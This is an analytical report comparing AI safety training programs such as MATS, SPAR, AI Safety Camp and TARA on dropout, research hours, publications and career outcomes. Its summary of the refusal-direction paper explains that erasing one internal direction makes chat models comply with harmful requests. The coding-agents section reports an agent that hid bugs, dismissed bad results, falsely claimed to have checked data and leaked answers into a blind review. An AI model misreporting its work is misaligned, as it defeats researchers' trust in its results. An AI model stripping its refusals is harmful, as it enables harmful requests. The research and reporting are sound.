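Few surveys have reached people who dropped out. TARA's final survey went to finishers, and only 8 of the 60 people active in AIS Collab Germany's summer 2024 round answered its feedback survey. Arb Research received 24 replies from a possible 249 AI Safety Camp alumni. The few complaints in those replies were about unsuccessful projects and badly organized teams, but people who dropped out early are unlikely to answer a survey years later. Most of what follows is therefore based on organizers' accounts and on how the programs work.

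Competing obligations are the most obvious cause of dropping out. Someone who does a program alongside a job has few free hours, and a bad week at work can use up all of them. A TARA participant who normally put in about 11 hours a week would then need to find 22 the next week to catch up. If they can't, the next session will build on material they haven't learned. After two or three such weeks, leaving can feel like the only sensible choice.

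Full-time participants can also get ill or have family emergencies, but they have usually put their jobs and courses on hold, and someone nearby will notice if they fall behind. In an online program, weeks can go by before anyone notices. One of the Finnish organizers found several participants very stressed and thought it was easy to lose track of some people entirely when they were spread across so many time zones.

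People also lose little by leaving a part-time program. A MATS participant who quits a month early gives up $6,400 and a place to live, and may have no job to go back to, whereas a SPAR participant who quits has their evenings free again. People who never turn up lose little too. In AIS Collab Germany's winter 2023 round, 55 of the 118 applicants didn't attend a single session, even though more than 95% had confirmed their places.

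Dropping out can have some benefits. Part-time programs are partly a way for people to find out whether they like the work, and someone who discovers after four weeks that they don't has learned something useful in a short time. Others might leave because they have found a full-time job in the field. Both count as failures in a completion rate. Completion rates also don't show whether people who finished lost interest, like the TARA participant who was less keen on a safety career afterward because the material had been so difficult.

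In research programs, one person's departure also affects everyone else on the project. If each participant has a 10% chance of leaving, a team of four has about a 34% chance of losing at least one person (1 − 0.9^4). If that person was running the experiments, the others have to learn how to use their code before they can continue. A full-time team can start on that the same day, but a team that meets once a week may need two weeks to agree on who will do it. The delay gives the remaining members a reason to leave as well.

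TARA avoided much of this by putting people in new pairs each week, so nobody depended on one partner. But some pairs were badly matched, and participants complained that differences in skill slowed them down. Rotation also works much better for exercises than for a research project, where people need to know what happened the week before.

Working alone isn't a good solution either. *Do not try to write your first research publication* argues that people without a team have less motivation, fewer obligations to others and no clear deadline, even when a senior scientist gives them one to three hours a week. A team therefore makes each member less likely to leave, but it also makes each departure more harmful. Which effect is larger probably depends on the team's size and whether its work can be divided into independent parts.

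Losing a leader does a project the most damage. An AI Safety Camp project may not survive without its research lead, so when the organizers review proposals, they ask whether prospective leads have the skills, time and commitment to follow through. SPAR's mentors are also volunteers with other obligations, and SPAR says they typically give a project 2 to 10 hours a week.

### What keeps people in

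To discourage dropouts, TARA had each participant pay a bond of 150 Australian dollars at the start and returned A$165 to those who met the attendance and project requirements. The bonuses for the 19 finishers came to A$285, which the A$300 in bonds from the two who didn't finish would have covered if TARA kept them.

The bond was a weak financial incentive. Someone who quit halfway through would have saved about 75 hours of work and lost A$165, or a little over two dollars for each hour saved. The bond may have worked more by making people think before they accepted a place, since anyone who doubted they could manage 14 Saturdays had a reason to say no. Some people are also much more reluctant to lose money they have already paid than to forgo the same amount in wages. But even a small deposit can put off people who are short of money, whom part-time programs are supposed to help.

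Everyone at TARA paid the bond, so there is no way to tell how much it contributed to the low dropout. They also met in person and had a teaching assistant, either of which could explain it. TARA now runs in enough cities that it could test the bond's effect by charging it in half of them, chosen at random after people have accepted their places, and comparing completion rates.

The Finnish bootcamp unintentionally created something like a financial bond. The organizers couldn't promise to pay for travel when they interviewed applicants, so they treated willingness to fly to Finland at one's own expense as a sign of commitment. Participants had bought their tickets by the time the project week approached.

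AI Safety Camp prefers to pay people. In its appeal for the eleventh edition, it describes stipends as "a commitment device" that also lets young researchers do without side jobs. Research leads get $500 more than team members and are paid first when money is short. That order makes sense if the aim is to keep projects going, since a team can usually manage without one member but not without its lead.

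For a team member who works 130 hours, the $1,000 stipend comes to less than $8 an hour. That could replace a few shifts at a part-time job, but not a salary. Whether it keeps people from leaving depends on when they get it. A payment at the start frees up time but gives no financial reason to stay, while a payment at the end gives a reason to stay but doesn't free up time. Tristan Williams supported the appeal but thought there was reasonable doubt about whether the stipends were worthwhile. Chris Leong, who led a project at the camp, said the money had reduced their stress and let them concentrate on the research.

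Leong also valued the camp's weekly meetings. Several times Leong finished work that they would otherwise have put off until the next day, because the team was expecting it. SPAR expects weekly team meetings and a mentor meeting every week or two. But AIS Collab Germany also had weekly meetings and lost half its participants in one round, so meetings alone can't be enough. A discussion group can go ahead without one of its members, whereas a research team notices when someone hasn't done their part.

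Meetings help more when someone can act on what they learn. The Finnish organizers regularly spoke with participants one-to-one and sometimes cut a participant's workload, because they thought doing less was far better than quitting. SPAR's first organizers had less contact with projects under way, and SPAR (2023) acknowledged that this made it harder to spot the ones going off track. Kairos now plans to hire research managers to support SPAR's less experienced mentors, which would bring the program closer to MATS.

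That first SPAR round gave at least its 17 participants from Berkeley another incentive to finish, because they could earn university credit for their research through the group's faculty advisor, Stuart Russell. Offering credit costs the program nothing and makes the project part of a student's degree instead of a competing commitment, but it doesn't help people who have already graduated.

Most programs also set a date by which participants have to show their work. TARA required a presentation, and AI Safety Camp's 2024 edition held its final presentations over four days in April and put recordings online. SPAR's spring 2025 round required a midterm and a final report and offered an optional poster session. The midterm report is probably more useful for preventing dropout, because it reveals a stalled project while there are six weeks left to rescue it. In MATS's extension, which had little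 formal structure, conference deadlines in May served the same purpose.

After some of their own participants dropped out, AIS Collab Germany's organizers similarly recommended compulsory exercises and final projects, perhaps with a small prize, and stricter conditions for the certificate. These changes might well make participants work harder, but they could also lower the completion rate, since people who now finish by attending discussions would also have to complete exercises and a project.

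## How deep the projects go

Participants in part-time programs get much less total research time than those in full-time programs, and they spend a larger share of it keeping the project going.

### From hours to research

Some of the work on a project takes about as long in a 5-hour week as in a 40-hour one. The team meets, people read newly published work, and everyone remembers where they left off. If these tasks take *f* hours a week, a project of *n* weeks at *h* hours a week leaves *n* × (*h* − *f*) hours for new research.

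None of the programs seems to have measured *f*, so the 3 hours used here are an assumption. At that value, an AI Safety Camp participant has 13 × (10 − 3) = 91 useful hours, and a MATS participant has 12 × (40 − 3) = 444. MATS takes 3.7 times the total hours but provides 4.9 times the useful hours.

| Program | Weeks | Hours a week | Total hours | Useful hours | Useful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
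| SPAR, lightest project | 13 | 5 | 65 | 26 | 40% |
| AI Safety Camp | 13 | 10 | 130 | 91 | 70% |
| SPAR, heaviest project | 13 | 20 | 260 | 221 | 85% |
| MATS | 12 | 40 | 480 | 444 | 93% |
| MATS with a six-month extension | 38 | 40 | 1,520 | 1,406 | 93% |

On the lightest SPAR projects, which take 5 hours a week, a participant gets 26 useful hours in three months, less than a MATS participant gets in one week. Working 10 hours a week on a project more than triples that. Someone with 10 hours a week is therefore better off with one project than with two 5-hour ones, which would give only 52 useful hours in total.

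Three hours a week is probably too low an estimate of the time lost in a full-time program. *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, a participant's account of January to March 2026, describes a team that spent much of every Thursday on progress updates, lunch and other activities together. If a full-time participant loses 8 hours a week this way, 384 useful hours remain and the ratio falls to 4.2. But the same participant thought most people at MATS worked far more than 40 hours a week, with 10 to 12 hours on weekdays and some more at weekends. At 52 hours a week, even with 8 lost, the ratio would be 5.8.

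### What the formula leaves out

Projects also involve some work that people do only once, mostly at the start. The MATS participant had never used a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI experiments, and tried several setups before finding a good one. If learning the tools and the topic takes 40 hours, the AI Safety Camp participant has 51 hours left and the MATS participant has 404, nearly eight times as many.

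Choosing a question can take even longer. The MATS participant's team spent about five of its twelve weeks trying out ideas, although most teams there seem to spend two weeks or less. Five full-time weeks come to 185 useful hours, twice what an AI Safety Camp participant has for the whole program. Part-time programs mostly avoid this delay by having the mentor or research lead provide the question. AI Safety Camp used to let teams develop their own projects, and some teams chose poorly.

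In other ways, the formula underrates part-time work. A project at 10 hours a week lasts as many months as one at 40, so people have just as many nights and weekends to think about it. This ought to help in theoretical research, where a good idea can be worth more than another week of work. But Charlie Steiner, an independent researcher who interviewed AI Safety Camp participants and mentors in 2022, worried that because theoretical work involves a lot of false starts, a short, fixed program pushes people toward projects that look more like engineering.

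Slow experiments also delay part-time researchers less, since they are away most of the week. The MATS participant first ran experiments overnight to have results by morning, and later used 32 GPUs for half an hour instead of 2 GPUs for eight hours, which is the same amount of computing. A part-time researcher who starts a run on Sunday and returns on Wednesday doesn't need results that quickly.

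Participants may be unable to pay for an experiment. MATS gave each participant $1,000 a week for computing at the time, and one participant and a teammate asked for another $3,000. A few people doing reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results) spent over $40,000 in three months. The participant had once expected to fund such research from a salary but came to think this was mostly impossible.

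Full-time participants can also save time by hearing what others are doing. The same participant dropped two ideas after learning in dinner conversations that other people were already pursuing them. A part-time team might have spent its whole program on one of those ideas.

Finally, several people can share a project. Four AI Safety Camp participants have 364 useful hours between them, not far short of one MATS participant. But hours split among several people aren't equivalent to the same number of hours from one person. In the camp's tenth edition, 23 people worked on interpreting models that predict series of numbers. At 10 hours a week each, they would have put in about 3,000 hours, more than six times what one person puts into a full MATS cohort, and they described their results as preliminary. Another team of four tested whether simple classifiers reading a model's internal activity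 could detect deception. They started from scratch in early January 2025 and submitted their work to a workshop in mid-February. At 10 hours a week each, those six weeks would come to about 240 hours.

### Checking the formula against real projects

The TARA organizers estimate that ARENA's five-week curriculum would take 25 weeks at TARA's pace. At about 11 hours a week, including study at home, that is roughly 270 hours, about a third more than ARENA takes to cover the same material.

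With 3 fixed hours, the formula predicts 23 weeks. This is close to 25, but the agreement is weaker than it looks, because TARA covered about one day of ARENA's course each week and 25 is the number of weekdays in five weeks. Some of the study at home was also learning that an ARENA participant would have done in class.

A project on soft optimization from AI Safety Camp's 2023 edition is a better test of depth, because people argued about how much work had gone into it. Soft optimization means building AI systems that pursue a goal only up to a point, so that a badly specified goal does less harm. An outside researcher guessed that the team's post had taken 24 person-weeks, assuming four people worked half-time for twelve weeks. A team member estimated 12 to 15 person-weeks and remembered working about 10 hours a week.

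The team member's estimate is plausible. The project had five team members besides its lead. At 10 hours a week each for twelve weeks, they would have worked 600 hours, or 15 full-time weeks. Subtracting the fixed hours leaves 420 hours, slightly less than one MATS participant has.

The outside researcher thought the post was a little weaker than one of their own, which had taken nine weeks. Nine full-time weeks have about 330 useful hours, so the camp team seems to have spent more time on a slightly weaker post. This is the opinion of one reader, who wrote one of the two posts. But a likely reason for a difference is that all five team members had to spend time learning the subject for a single project. The team member said that they were all beginners, had spent much of the time learning about the topic, and had found it hard to do this part-time.

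Participants in the camp worked on projects of roughly 100 hours. Those Steiner interviewed accepted that this was short and that they could have been more ambitious. They wanted to make something they were proud of. Before the interviews, Steiner guessed that research results made up about 25% of the camp's value, and afterwards he lowered this to 15%. He thought the camp was more useful for helping people find out whether research suited them and show others what they could do.

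### Publication records

MATS has the most detailed publication figures. Its *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026) counts the participants in each cohort who have since published. It counts repeat participants in their latest cohort, so people who did only the main program appear separately from those who continued to an extension.

| Cohort | Published, main program only | Published, with extension |
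|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Sixth | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Seventh | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Eighth | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| All four | 69 of 116 (59%) | 134 of 179 (75%) |

In every cohort, people who did an extension were more likely to publish. Some of the difference must come from selection, because getting an extension required a good research plan and, at least in 2024, a mentor's endorsement. MATS could also partly predict from applications who would publish. Given one participant who later published and one who didn't, its model gave the one who published the higher score about three quarters of the time, although MATS tested the model on the same people it had used to build it. In the eighth and ninth cohorts, the best single predictor was an already strong publication record.

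The figures also include papers that participants wrote on other projects after leaving. Recent participants have had less time to publish. In the ninth cohort, which had only just finished, the share was 14% among those listed under the main program.

Almost all participants in the 2024 MATS extension wanted to extend because, after ten weeks, their research was just gaining momentum and was still far from publishable. Many said the extension was the only part of the program in which they produced work that outsiders could judge.

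About 75% of the MATS participants surveyed then published something. Only 18 of 36 answered the survey, so that figure is uncertain, but it matches the 76% in MATS's own publication tracker. MATS's summary gives the share with a peer-reviewed paper as 57% of those who published in one place and 57% of everyone in another, so the true overall figure could be anywhere from 43% to 57%. A participant who completes the ten-week program and the four-month extension has about 960 useful hours, more than ten times as many as in AI Safety Camp.

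In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, based on a 2024 survey, 68% of the alumni who replied had published alignment research during or after the program. "Published" here includes LessWrong posts, which were the most common kind of publication and which 45% had written. MATS now lists more than 215 publications over four years, with over 17,000 citations.

SPAR tells applicants that most of its projects lead to papers or preprints co-authored by participants, and that NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, have accepted some of them. It doesn't give a count. *SPAR Spring 2026* announced more than 130 projects for that round alone, so "most" would mean at least 66 papers from three months' work, almost a third of what MATS lists for four years. SPAR may be counting short preprints that MATS would leave out, or basing the claim on earlier, smaller rounds.

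It is unsurprising that SPAR teams produce papers. Four people each working 20 hours a week have 884 useful hours between them, twice as many as one MATS participant, though four people working 5 hours a week have only 104. Many teams also keep working after the program ends, and mentors can pass a project on to new people. One project on SPAR's spring 2026 list, a test of how well AI agents understand their own situation, continued work that its mentors had started with other participants.

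The results AI Safety Camp lists from its tenth edition are more varied. One team submitted a paper to AAAI, a large AI conference, on how much language models rely on punctuation. Another worked with the researcher Abram Demski, who gave lectures and met each participant one-to-one every week, and two of its members became co-authors of Demski's paper. Other teams made videos and handed out flyers about AI risks, or began developing a course on legal liability. A count of conference papers would leave out most of this work, and a flyer campaign is hard to compare with hours of research.

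### A paper that went through both formats

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) is the best-known paper to come out of a part-time project and one of the best-known from MATS. It examines why chat models refuse harmful requests. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In each of 13 open models, the researchers found one direction in this space that largely controlled refusal. When they erased it, the model complied with harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones.

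Andy Arditi had started on the question in SPAR, in a project supervised by Nina Rimsky (now Nina Panickssery). *Refusal mechanisms*, published in December 2023, presents preliminary experiments on one model, Llama-2-7b-chat. The SPAR team wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests, all asking how to make something, such as a bomb or a pie. It then copied parts of the model's internal activity from a harmful request into a harmless one to see which parts caused a refusal. Copying the activity of six components was enough to make the model refuse to explain how to make a pie.

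The team also calculated the average difference between these components' output on harmful and harmless requests, and called it a "refusal direction". Adding it caused refusals, and subtracting it could prevent them. The team therefore had the main idea of the later paper by the end of the part-time stage, but had tried it on only one model and one type of request. It left other kinds of refusal, and tricks for getting around refusals, for later.

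Arditi then joined MATS for its winter 2023–24 cohort, under Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The new team first tried to trace the whole mechanism behind refusal. It found a rough outline but learned little from it, and went back to the single direction. Nanda later called this a fallback Arditi had devised from partial results, and admitted underrating it. The resulting paper became Nanda's most cited MATS paper, with more than 400 citations.

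The team posted a preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, in late April 2024 and the full paper in June. NeurIPS accepted it for its main conference. That year's extension began on April 1, so the paper appeared well after the main program had ended. Working full-time gave the team enough time to continue after one approach failed, while a team whose members each had 91 useful hours might have had to stop at that point.

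Panickssery had been a MATS participant only a few months before supervising the SPAR project, according to MATS, and co-authored the final paper. This fits the SPAR founders' view that recent MATS participants could be good mentors.

Arditi's case shows that a few months of part-time work can produce an idea worth a full-time project, even when the part-time results would not be enough for a conference paper. But it is only one case, which people know about because it went so well, and Arditi might have reached the same result by starting in MATS.

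### The dispute over AI Safety Camp's papers

In early 2024 AI Safety Camp was running out of money, and its appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, started an argument about its research. One critic looked through the papers the camp had listed for donors and found that all but two dated from 2021 or earlier. One of the newer papers was in a second-tier journal and the other was in a NeurIPS workshop, which is easier to get into than the main conference. The critic counted 52 participants in the latest finished edition and thought this was too little research for that many people.

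Linsefors replied that the list covered only papers that came directly from camp projects, and that most of the camp's value was in what people learned. Many alumni had published a lot since. Remmelt Ellen, the other organizer, said the camp didn't push teams toward selective journals or conferences, and pointed to about 50 research outputs, including forum posts. Ellen argued that much of the field's most valued work had first appeared outside peer-reviewed journals.

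The critic accepted some of this but thought peer review was still a basic check that work is new, clear and reasonably sound. This seems right for experimental research, which has established standards. Peer review is less useful for the camp's more speculative projects, which few conference reviewers would know how to judge.

A former participant said the list had only about eight papers since 2018, so the rate hadn't fallen much. The participant argued that the list therefore gave people who thought well of the early camps no reason to think worse of the later ones. The project this person started at the camp was still going at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behavior.

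Participants' limited hours explain part of the low number of papers. If the 52 participants each had 91 useful hours, they had about 4,700 in total, as many as eleven MATS participants. In MATS's fifth and sixth cohorts, a little over half of those who did only the main program have published since, so a group of eleven would include six or seven published authors. The camp's 2022 and 2023 editions together had two papers on the list. The comparison favors MATS because its figure includes later work and counts every co-author of a shared paper, and because many MATS participants start with a stronger record. Even so, after accounting for hours, the gap between the programs is much smaller than their participant numbers suggest.

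Someone who assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, made a separate criticism that low hours don't explain. They found only a small fraction of the research leads and plans for the 2023 edition promising, a clear decline from earlier years, and recommended against funding it. More time won't help a team much if its research question is bad. Linsefors said the camp accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a plausible way of reducing AI risk and no serious downside, because nobody knows which approach will work. Some weak projects are a predictable result of that policy.

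### Coding agents and part-time research

Since early 2026, researchers have been able to leave much of an experiment to a coding agent, an AI system that writes code, runs it and reports the results. This could suit part-time researchers particularly well, since an agent can work while they are at their jobs. Nobody seems to have measured this, so the evidence consists of individual researchers' accounts.

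*Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* (2026) describes how delegating an experiment to an AI agent works when it goes well. The researcher explains the experiment to the agent, which runs it from start to finish on a rented GPU while the researcher does something else. The researcher later reads the report and corrects it. In another case from 2026, a researcher provided the idea and about two hours of direction and review. An agent designed the experiment, wrote the code, ran 400 queries and analyzed the results within about a day.

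If every experiment took two hours of a person's time and a day to run, an AI Safety Camp participant with 91 useful hours could do about 45 experiments, and a MATS participant with 444 could do 222. Both would get far more done than before, but the MATS participant would still do 4.9 times as many experiments.

The ratio shrinks if each experiment depends on the result of the last. The MATS participant can then do only one each working day, or 60 in twelve weeks, while the part-time participant can still do about 45 if they spread their hours over the week. With two independent lines of experiments, the MATS participant can do 120. If they can pay for enough GPUs to get results within the hour, they can again do nearly five times as many as the part-time participant. Agents therefore help part-time researchers catch up mainly when experiments are slow and too expensive to speed up.

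Agents might also reduce the weekly fixed hours. *Tips on leveraging AI* recommends ending every experiment with a short report that makes sense on its own months later. This would help someone returning to the project after several days away. If such reports cut the fixed hours from 3 to 2 in both formats, the ratio would fall from 4.9 to 4.4.

Checking the agent's work takes up much of the time it saves, though. *Tips on leveraging AI* describes reviewing as the biggest drain on the researcher's time and switching between several agents as tiring. The MATS participant could supervise two experiments at once, but when they tried four, all four had serious logical flaws. Their agent hid bugs, dismissed bad results as noise and claimed to have checked data it had barely looked at. When they asked for a blind review, it often put the answer in the file name. These accounts involve models from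 the first half of 2026, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

Many SPAR participants have no research experience, so they are less likely to notice these problems, and they also wait longer for someone else to notice them. The MATS participant sometimes learned at the weekly meeting that a full day's work could never have succeeded. Someone who works 10 hours a week would lose most of a week's work that way.

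Cost is another obstacle. The MATS participant used a $200-a-month subscription that MATS paid for. Three months would cost $600 of the $1,000 that AI Safety Camp offers team members when it has the money.

Agents may also change what mentors want from part-time participants. A researcher quoted by Willison (2026) used to ask a student for a quick experiment to see whether an idea was worth pursuing, and now gets a first answer from an agent and a few days of GPU time. Many short part-time projects, including the SPAR work on refusal, have been experiments of this kind. Mentors may still want a team for work that agents do badly, such as finding the flaw in an experiment that seems to have succeeded, but this work is harder to teach in 91 hours.

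## How many participants go on to full-time safety work

Several programs advertise the share of participants who go on to work in AI safety, because every participant can finish and publish without any of them joining the field. The figures range from a little over 35% for the Anthropic Fellows Program to 90% for LASR Labs, but these two programs count such different things that the gap doesn't show which does better.

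### What goes into a conversion rate

Calculating a conversion rate requires deciding what counts as conversion, whom to include and how long to wait before checking. Each decision can greatly change the result, even if nobody disputes what happened to each person.

TARA, the part-time Saturday course, tells applicants that 60% of surveyed 2025 graduates got a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year (TARA, 2026). That is nine of the 15 graduates it tracked. But 19 people graduated and 21 started, so the same nine are 47% of graduates and 43% of starters.

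The lower figures assume that none of the four untracked graduates found full-time safety work. If all four did, the rate among graduates would be 13 out of 19, or 68%. The true rate is therefore between 47% and 68%. It is probably below 60%, because graduates who found such work tend to be easier to reach.

TARA also counts fellowships, which are usually a few more months of training rather than a job, and it doesn't report how many of the nine had only a fellowship. If five did, the other four would be 19% of the people who started. TARA counts anyone who got a place within the year, so someone who did a three-month fellowship and then went back to their old job would still count as a success.

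The share of participants in full-time safety work can depend heavily on when it is measured. ARENA reported that when its fourth round ended, four of the 33 participants (12%) had full-time AI safety roles, and another 24 were applying for them or planned to. If half of those 24 had found one within a year, the rate for the same course would have risen to 48%.

At the end of its sixth round, ARENA counted four participants with confirmed offers to start or continue full-time technical safety work within four months. At least two others had applications in progress. Some of the four may have been continuing in jobs they already had, so fewer than four may have been new to full-time safety work.

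Following up with participants later gives them more time to find work but makes them harder to trace. After two or three years, many will have done other programs, and each program can count the same person as its own success.

### Arb Research's study of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp's organizers commissioned the most detailed study of a part-time research program from Arb Research, a research consultancy. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin wrote the study for Arb, which has ties to the camp. AI Safety Camp lists Arb among the organizations that grew out of conversations at the camp, and two of Arb's founders among the camp's alumni.

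Holton and Yagudin set out to measure how many new researchers the camp produces. They reasoned that a field's output depends on how many researchers it has, how hard they work, how productive they are and how well they are matched to projects. A short camp probably has no lasting effect on anyone's effort or productivity. The number of researchers can also keep growing, while the other factors have upper limits.

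Holton and Yagudin traced 101 participants from the camp's fourth, fifth and sixth editions, all of which were online. The earliest was in 2020, and enough time had passed for participants to have published something. Of the 101, 21 (20.8%) had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterward, not counting the camp project or any follow-on work.

Some of those 21 already had research experience in AI or a related field, so they may not have needed the camp. The other eight (7.9%) plausibly turned toward AI safety after attending. They included Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research, and Alex Mallen, who went to EleutherAI.

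The survey covered all editions and got 24 replies. Four people (16.7%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, though a later passage of the study gives the number as five. Eight said it had encouraged them somewhat, but they were already moving toward alignment research. If the camp was pivotal for none of the participants who didn't reply, the rate is four out of 249, or 1.6%.

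Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the evaluator, Arb, was one of the people who called the camp pivotal. The study discloses this, but only four or five people gave that answer, so his response makes a difference to the result.

Holton and Yagudin trusted the 7.9% figure most, because people with strong feelings about a program are more likely to answer its survey. They estimated with 70% confidence that the camp turns 5–10% of its participants into researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

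The range is probably too narrow. With eight people out of 101, chance alone gives a 70% range of about 5% to 11% and a 95% range of about 4% to 15%. These ranges don't account for mistakes in judging people's careers from public information, which could make the estimate too high or too low. One of the eight might have entered the field without the camp, while someone who took a job in policy or operations and never published anything couldn't have been counted among the eight.

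Publications are also an imperfect sign of full-time work. A doctoral student who writes one safety paper and then moves on to something else would still be counted. The 7.9% is therefore an estimate of the share of people who changed direction, and the share now in full-time safety jobs could be higher or lower.

Looser definitions of success give the camp much higher figures. Of the 24 people who answered the survey, 17 (71%) worked in AI safety or had a side project in it. Of the 101 people traced, 67 (66%) had written something about AI or AI safety, counting LessWrong posts. Depending on the definition, an organizer could accurately quote 71%, 66%, 21%, 8% or 2% from this study.

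Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that their samples are small and that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so even those whose careers changed sharply afterward may not have needed it. They also say that they assumed more safety research is good and that the camp does no harm to participants or the field, and that they did not assess the quality of the new researchers' work.

Still, the result surprised Holton, who had expected that nearly everyone was already heading into the field and that few had really changed direction.

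### The cost of a new researcher

In the same study, Holton and Yagudin estimated what the camp spends for each new researcher. They assumed about 100 participants and used the organizers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year. A rate of 5–10% would produce five to ten new researchers a year, at $6,000 each in the best case ($60,000 divided by ten) and $60,000 each in the worst ($300,000 divided by five).

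The study's summary gives a narrower range of $12,000 to $30,000. The lower end combines the small budget with the 5% rate, and the upper end combines the large budget with the 10% rate. This would make sense if a better-funded camp converted more people, but the study gives no evidence that it does. Stipends made up most of the difference between a small and a large budget in the camp's later appeal.

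Each new researcher would cost about $37,000 to $187,000 if the conversion rate is 1.6%, or about $3,000 to $14,000 if it is 20.8%.

Holton and Yagudin compared the camp with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. They estimated that the fund paid about $53,000 a year for someone learning to do safety research and about $80,000 for a working researcher. They concluded that the camp would cost about the same or less, even if every training grant produced a researcher who would otherwise have stayed out of the field.

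This comparison favors the camp. After a few months on a part-time project, a camp participant is usually much less prepared than someone who has trained full-time for a year, and another program or funder often pays for the rest of the participant's training. Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that the two programs serve people at different stages of their careers.

Their figures also leave out participants' unpaid time. At the camp's current 10 hours a week, 100 people put in about 13,000 hours, or 1,300 to 2,600 hours for each new researcher. The participants who don't become researchers also learn something, so much of that time isn't wasted.

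The study has no equivalent estimate for MATS. Ryan Kidd, who heads MATS, explained in a reply that the program prioritizes acceleration over conversion. By acceleration he meant helping people already on their way into the field do good research sooner. Producing a researcher from scratch takes a long time, many people drop out, and good mentors are scarce. At the time, MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, and some of those it rejected had already done AI safety research.

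Arb's test would work badly for such a program. A MATS participant who had already published on AI safety could never count as a new researcher, however much the program had helped, so a low score would mostly reflect whom MATS admits.

### Counting alumni without a rate

In its appeal for the eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp reports that its alumni took 43 jobs in AI safety and started 10 organizations. The list under that claim describes only 29 entries as jobs, plus one as a contract. It also includes at least 16 founders, seven interns and four people on a scholars program, so the 43 must include some of those.

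The organizers list only the jobs they know about, so the true number could be much higher. They also don't say how many alumni they checked, which makes it impossible to calculate a rate. Some individual stories are encouraging, though. Marcel Mir, the law graduate who joined the ninth edition, was about to move to Brussels for a job at the Center for Democracy and Technology. Tristan Williams said two members of their camp team had gone from being quite interested in AI safety to making it their focus.

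In 2026, Kairos used a stricter count and identified about 80 people who had gone into full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after taking part in its programs. Its programs include SPAR and Pathfinder, which funds and mentors the organizers of university AI safety groups. An AI agent went through all of Kairos's past program data to find people who now worked in the field. Staff then checked each person, including whether their employer focused on AI safety or policy.

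This method probably undercounts. The manual check removes people the agent included by mistake, but nobody checks everyone it left out. Kairos's definition also excludes fellowships, and presumably most doctoral students and independent researchers, so it misses some people whom TARA or MATS would count.

Kairos doesn't say how many of the 80 came from SPAR or how many former participants the search covered. SPAR's autumn 2025 and spring 2026 rounds had about 700 places in total, so if the search covered both, the 80 were probably less than about 11% of the former participants it covered. Including earlier rounds and Pathfinder would lower that share further.

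But the share of SPAR participants who eventually work in the field could be higher than 11%. SPAR has grown fivefold under Kairos, so most of its alumni are recent, and some are still at university. Suppose 20% of participants find a full-time role, but only after a year. If last year's round had 100 people and this year's has 500, a count today would show only 20 of 600 people in full-time roles, or 3%. Kairos could avoid this problem by publishing the rate and the number of participants for each round.

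When Kairos started in 2024, it expected its most promising participants to take one to three years to start making a difference. It now believes they take five to nine months, mainly because they feel more urgency. Some have dropped out of university to work on AI safety, and others have left well-paid jobs to train for it.

The estimate applies to roughly the top 10% of SPAR participants and the top 30% at Pathfinder. In a SPAR round of 500 people, it would cover about 50. Kairos doesn't explain how it measured the time, and "impact" may not mean a job. The estimate may also be circular, because participants who move into the field quickly may look promising for that reason.

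### BlueDot's 2022 course

The best figures covering a whole intake of a part-time program come from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Its 2022 alignment course consisted of readings and group discussions, so it was more like AIS Collab Germany than SPAR. BlueDot received 450 applications and offered 342 places.

From the application forms and résumés, BlueDot estimated that 18 of the 342 people (5%) were already working on AI safety. About two years later, it looked each of them up on LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs, and sent out a survey in January 2024. It concluded that 123 were now working more or less full-time on AI safety, which is 36%. (BlueDot gives it as 37%.)

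Looking up every participant is much better than relying on survey responses, since people who have lost interest in AI safety may ignore a survey but still have a LinkedIn profile. However, a profile may not show whether a machine learning job is related to safety. BlueDot, which had a stake in the result, also had to judge whether safety was the motive for people's work.

The 342 people are those who received offers, and some probably never came. BlueDot didn't reliably record attendance in 2022, so it can't say how many took part. If 250 people took part, including all 123, the rate among participants would be 49%.

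Fewer than 123 people moved into the field, since 18 were already working in AI safety. If all 18 stayed, 105 of the other 324 (32%) joined them. Of those 105, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had some idea of how to get there. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot believes most of them wouldn't be in the field without the course.

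Twenty of the 342 people is 6%, within Arb's range of 5–10% for AI Safety Camp. The match may be a coincidence, because BlueDot based its figure on people's stated plans, while Arb looked at publications and research experience. But in both BlueDot's data and Arb's survey, people already heading for the field clearly outnumber those who changed direction.

BlueDot's result also makes the high rates at full-time programs less impressive. About a third of the people BlueDot offered places on a discussion course, with no research project or stipend, were working in the field two years later. BlueDot accepted about three quarters of its applicants, and the full-time programs are far more selective.

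### Alumni of the full-time programs

In August 2026, MATS reported that 75% of alumni who had graduated before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. In May, MATS (2026) had reported 80% for alumni who had graduated before 2025. The inclusion of another year of graduates probably explains most of the drop.

MATS had about 280 alumni from before 2025 and another 170 from 2025, according to its survey and publication data. If 80% of the older group and 75% of all alumni were working in the field, then roughly 67% of the 2025 graduates were. Some of the other 2025 graduates may need more time to enter the field.

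MATS doesn't define "working in AI safety/security" on either page or say how many alumni it traced. It is unclear, for example, whether someone in a MATS extension counts. That could matter for recent graduates, since about three quarters of the eighth cohort (summer 2025) did an extension, and extensions can now last a year.

An older survey by MATS staff, *MATS alumni impact analysis*, has replies from 72 people who took part in the first four programs, up to summer 2023. In 2024, 78% of them were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. If only permanent jobs counted, the rate would be below 49%.

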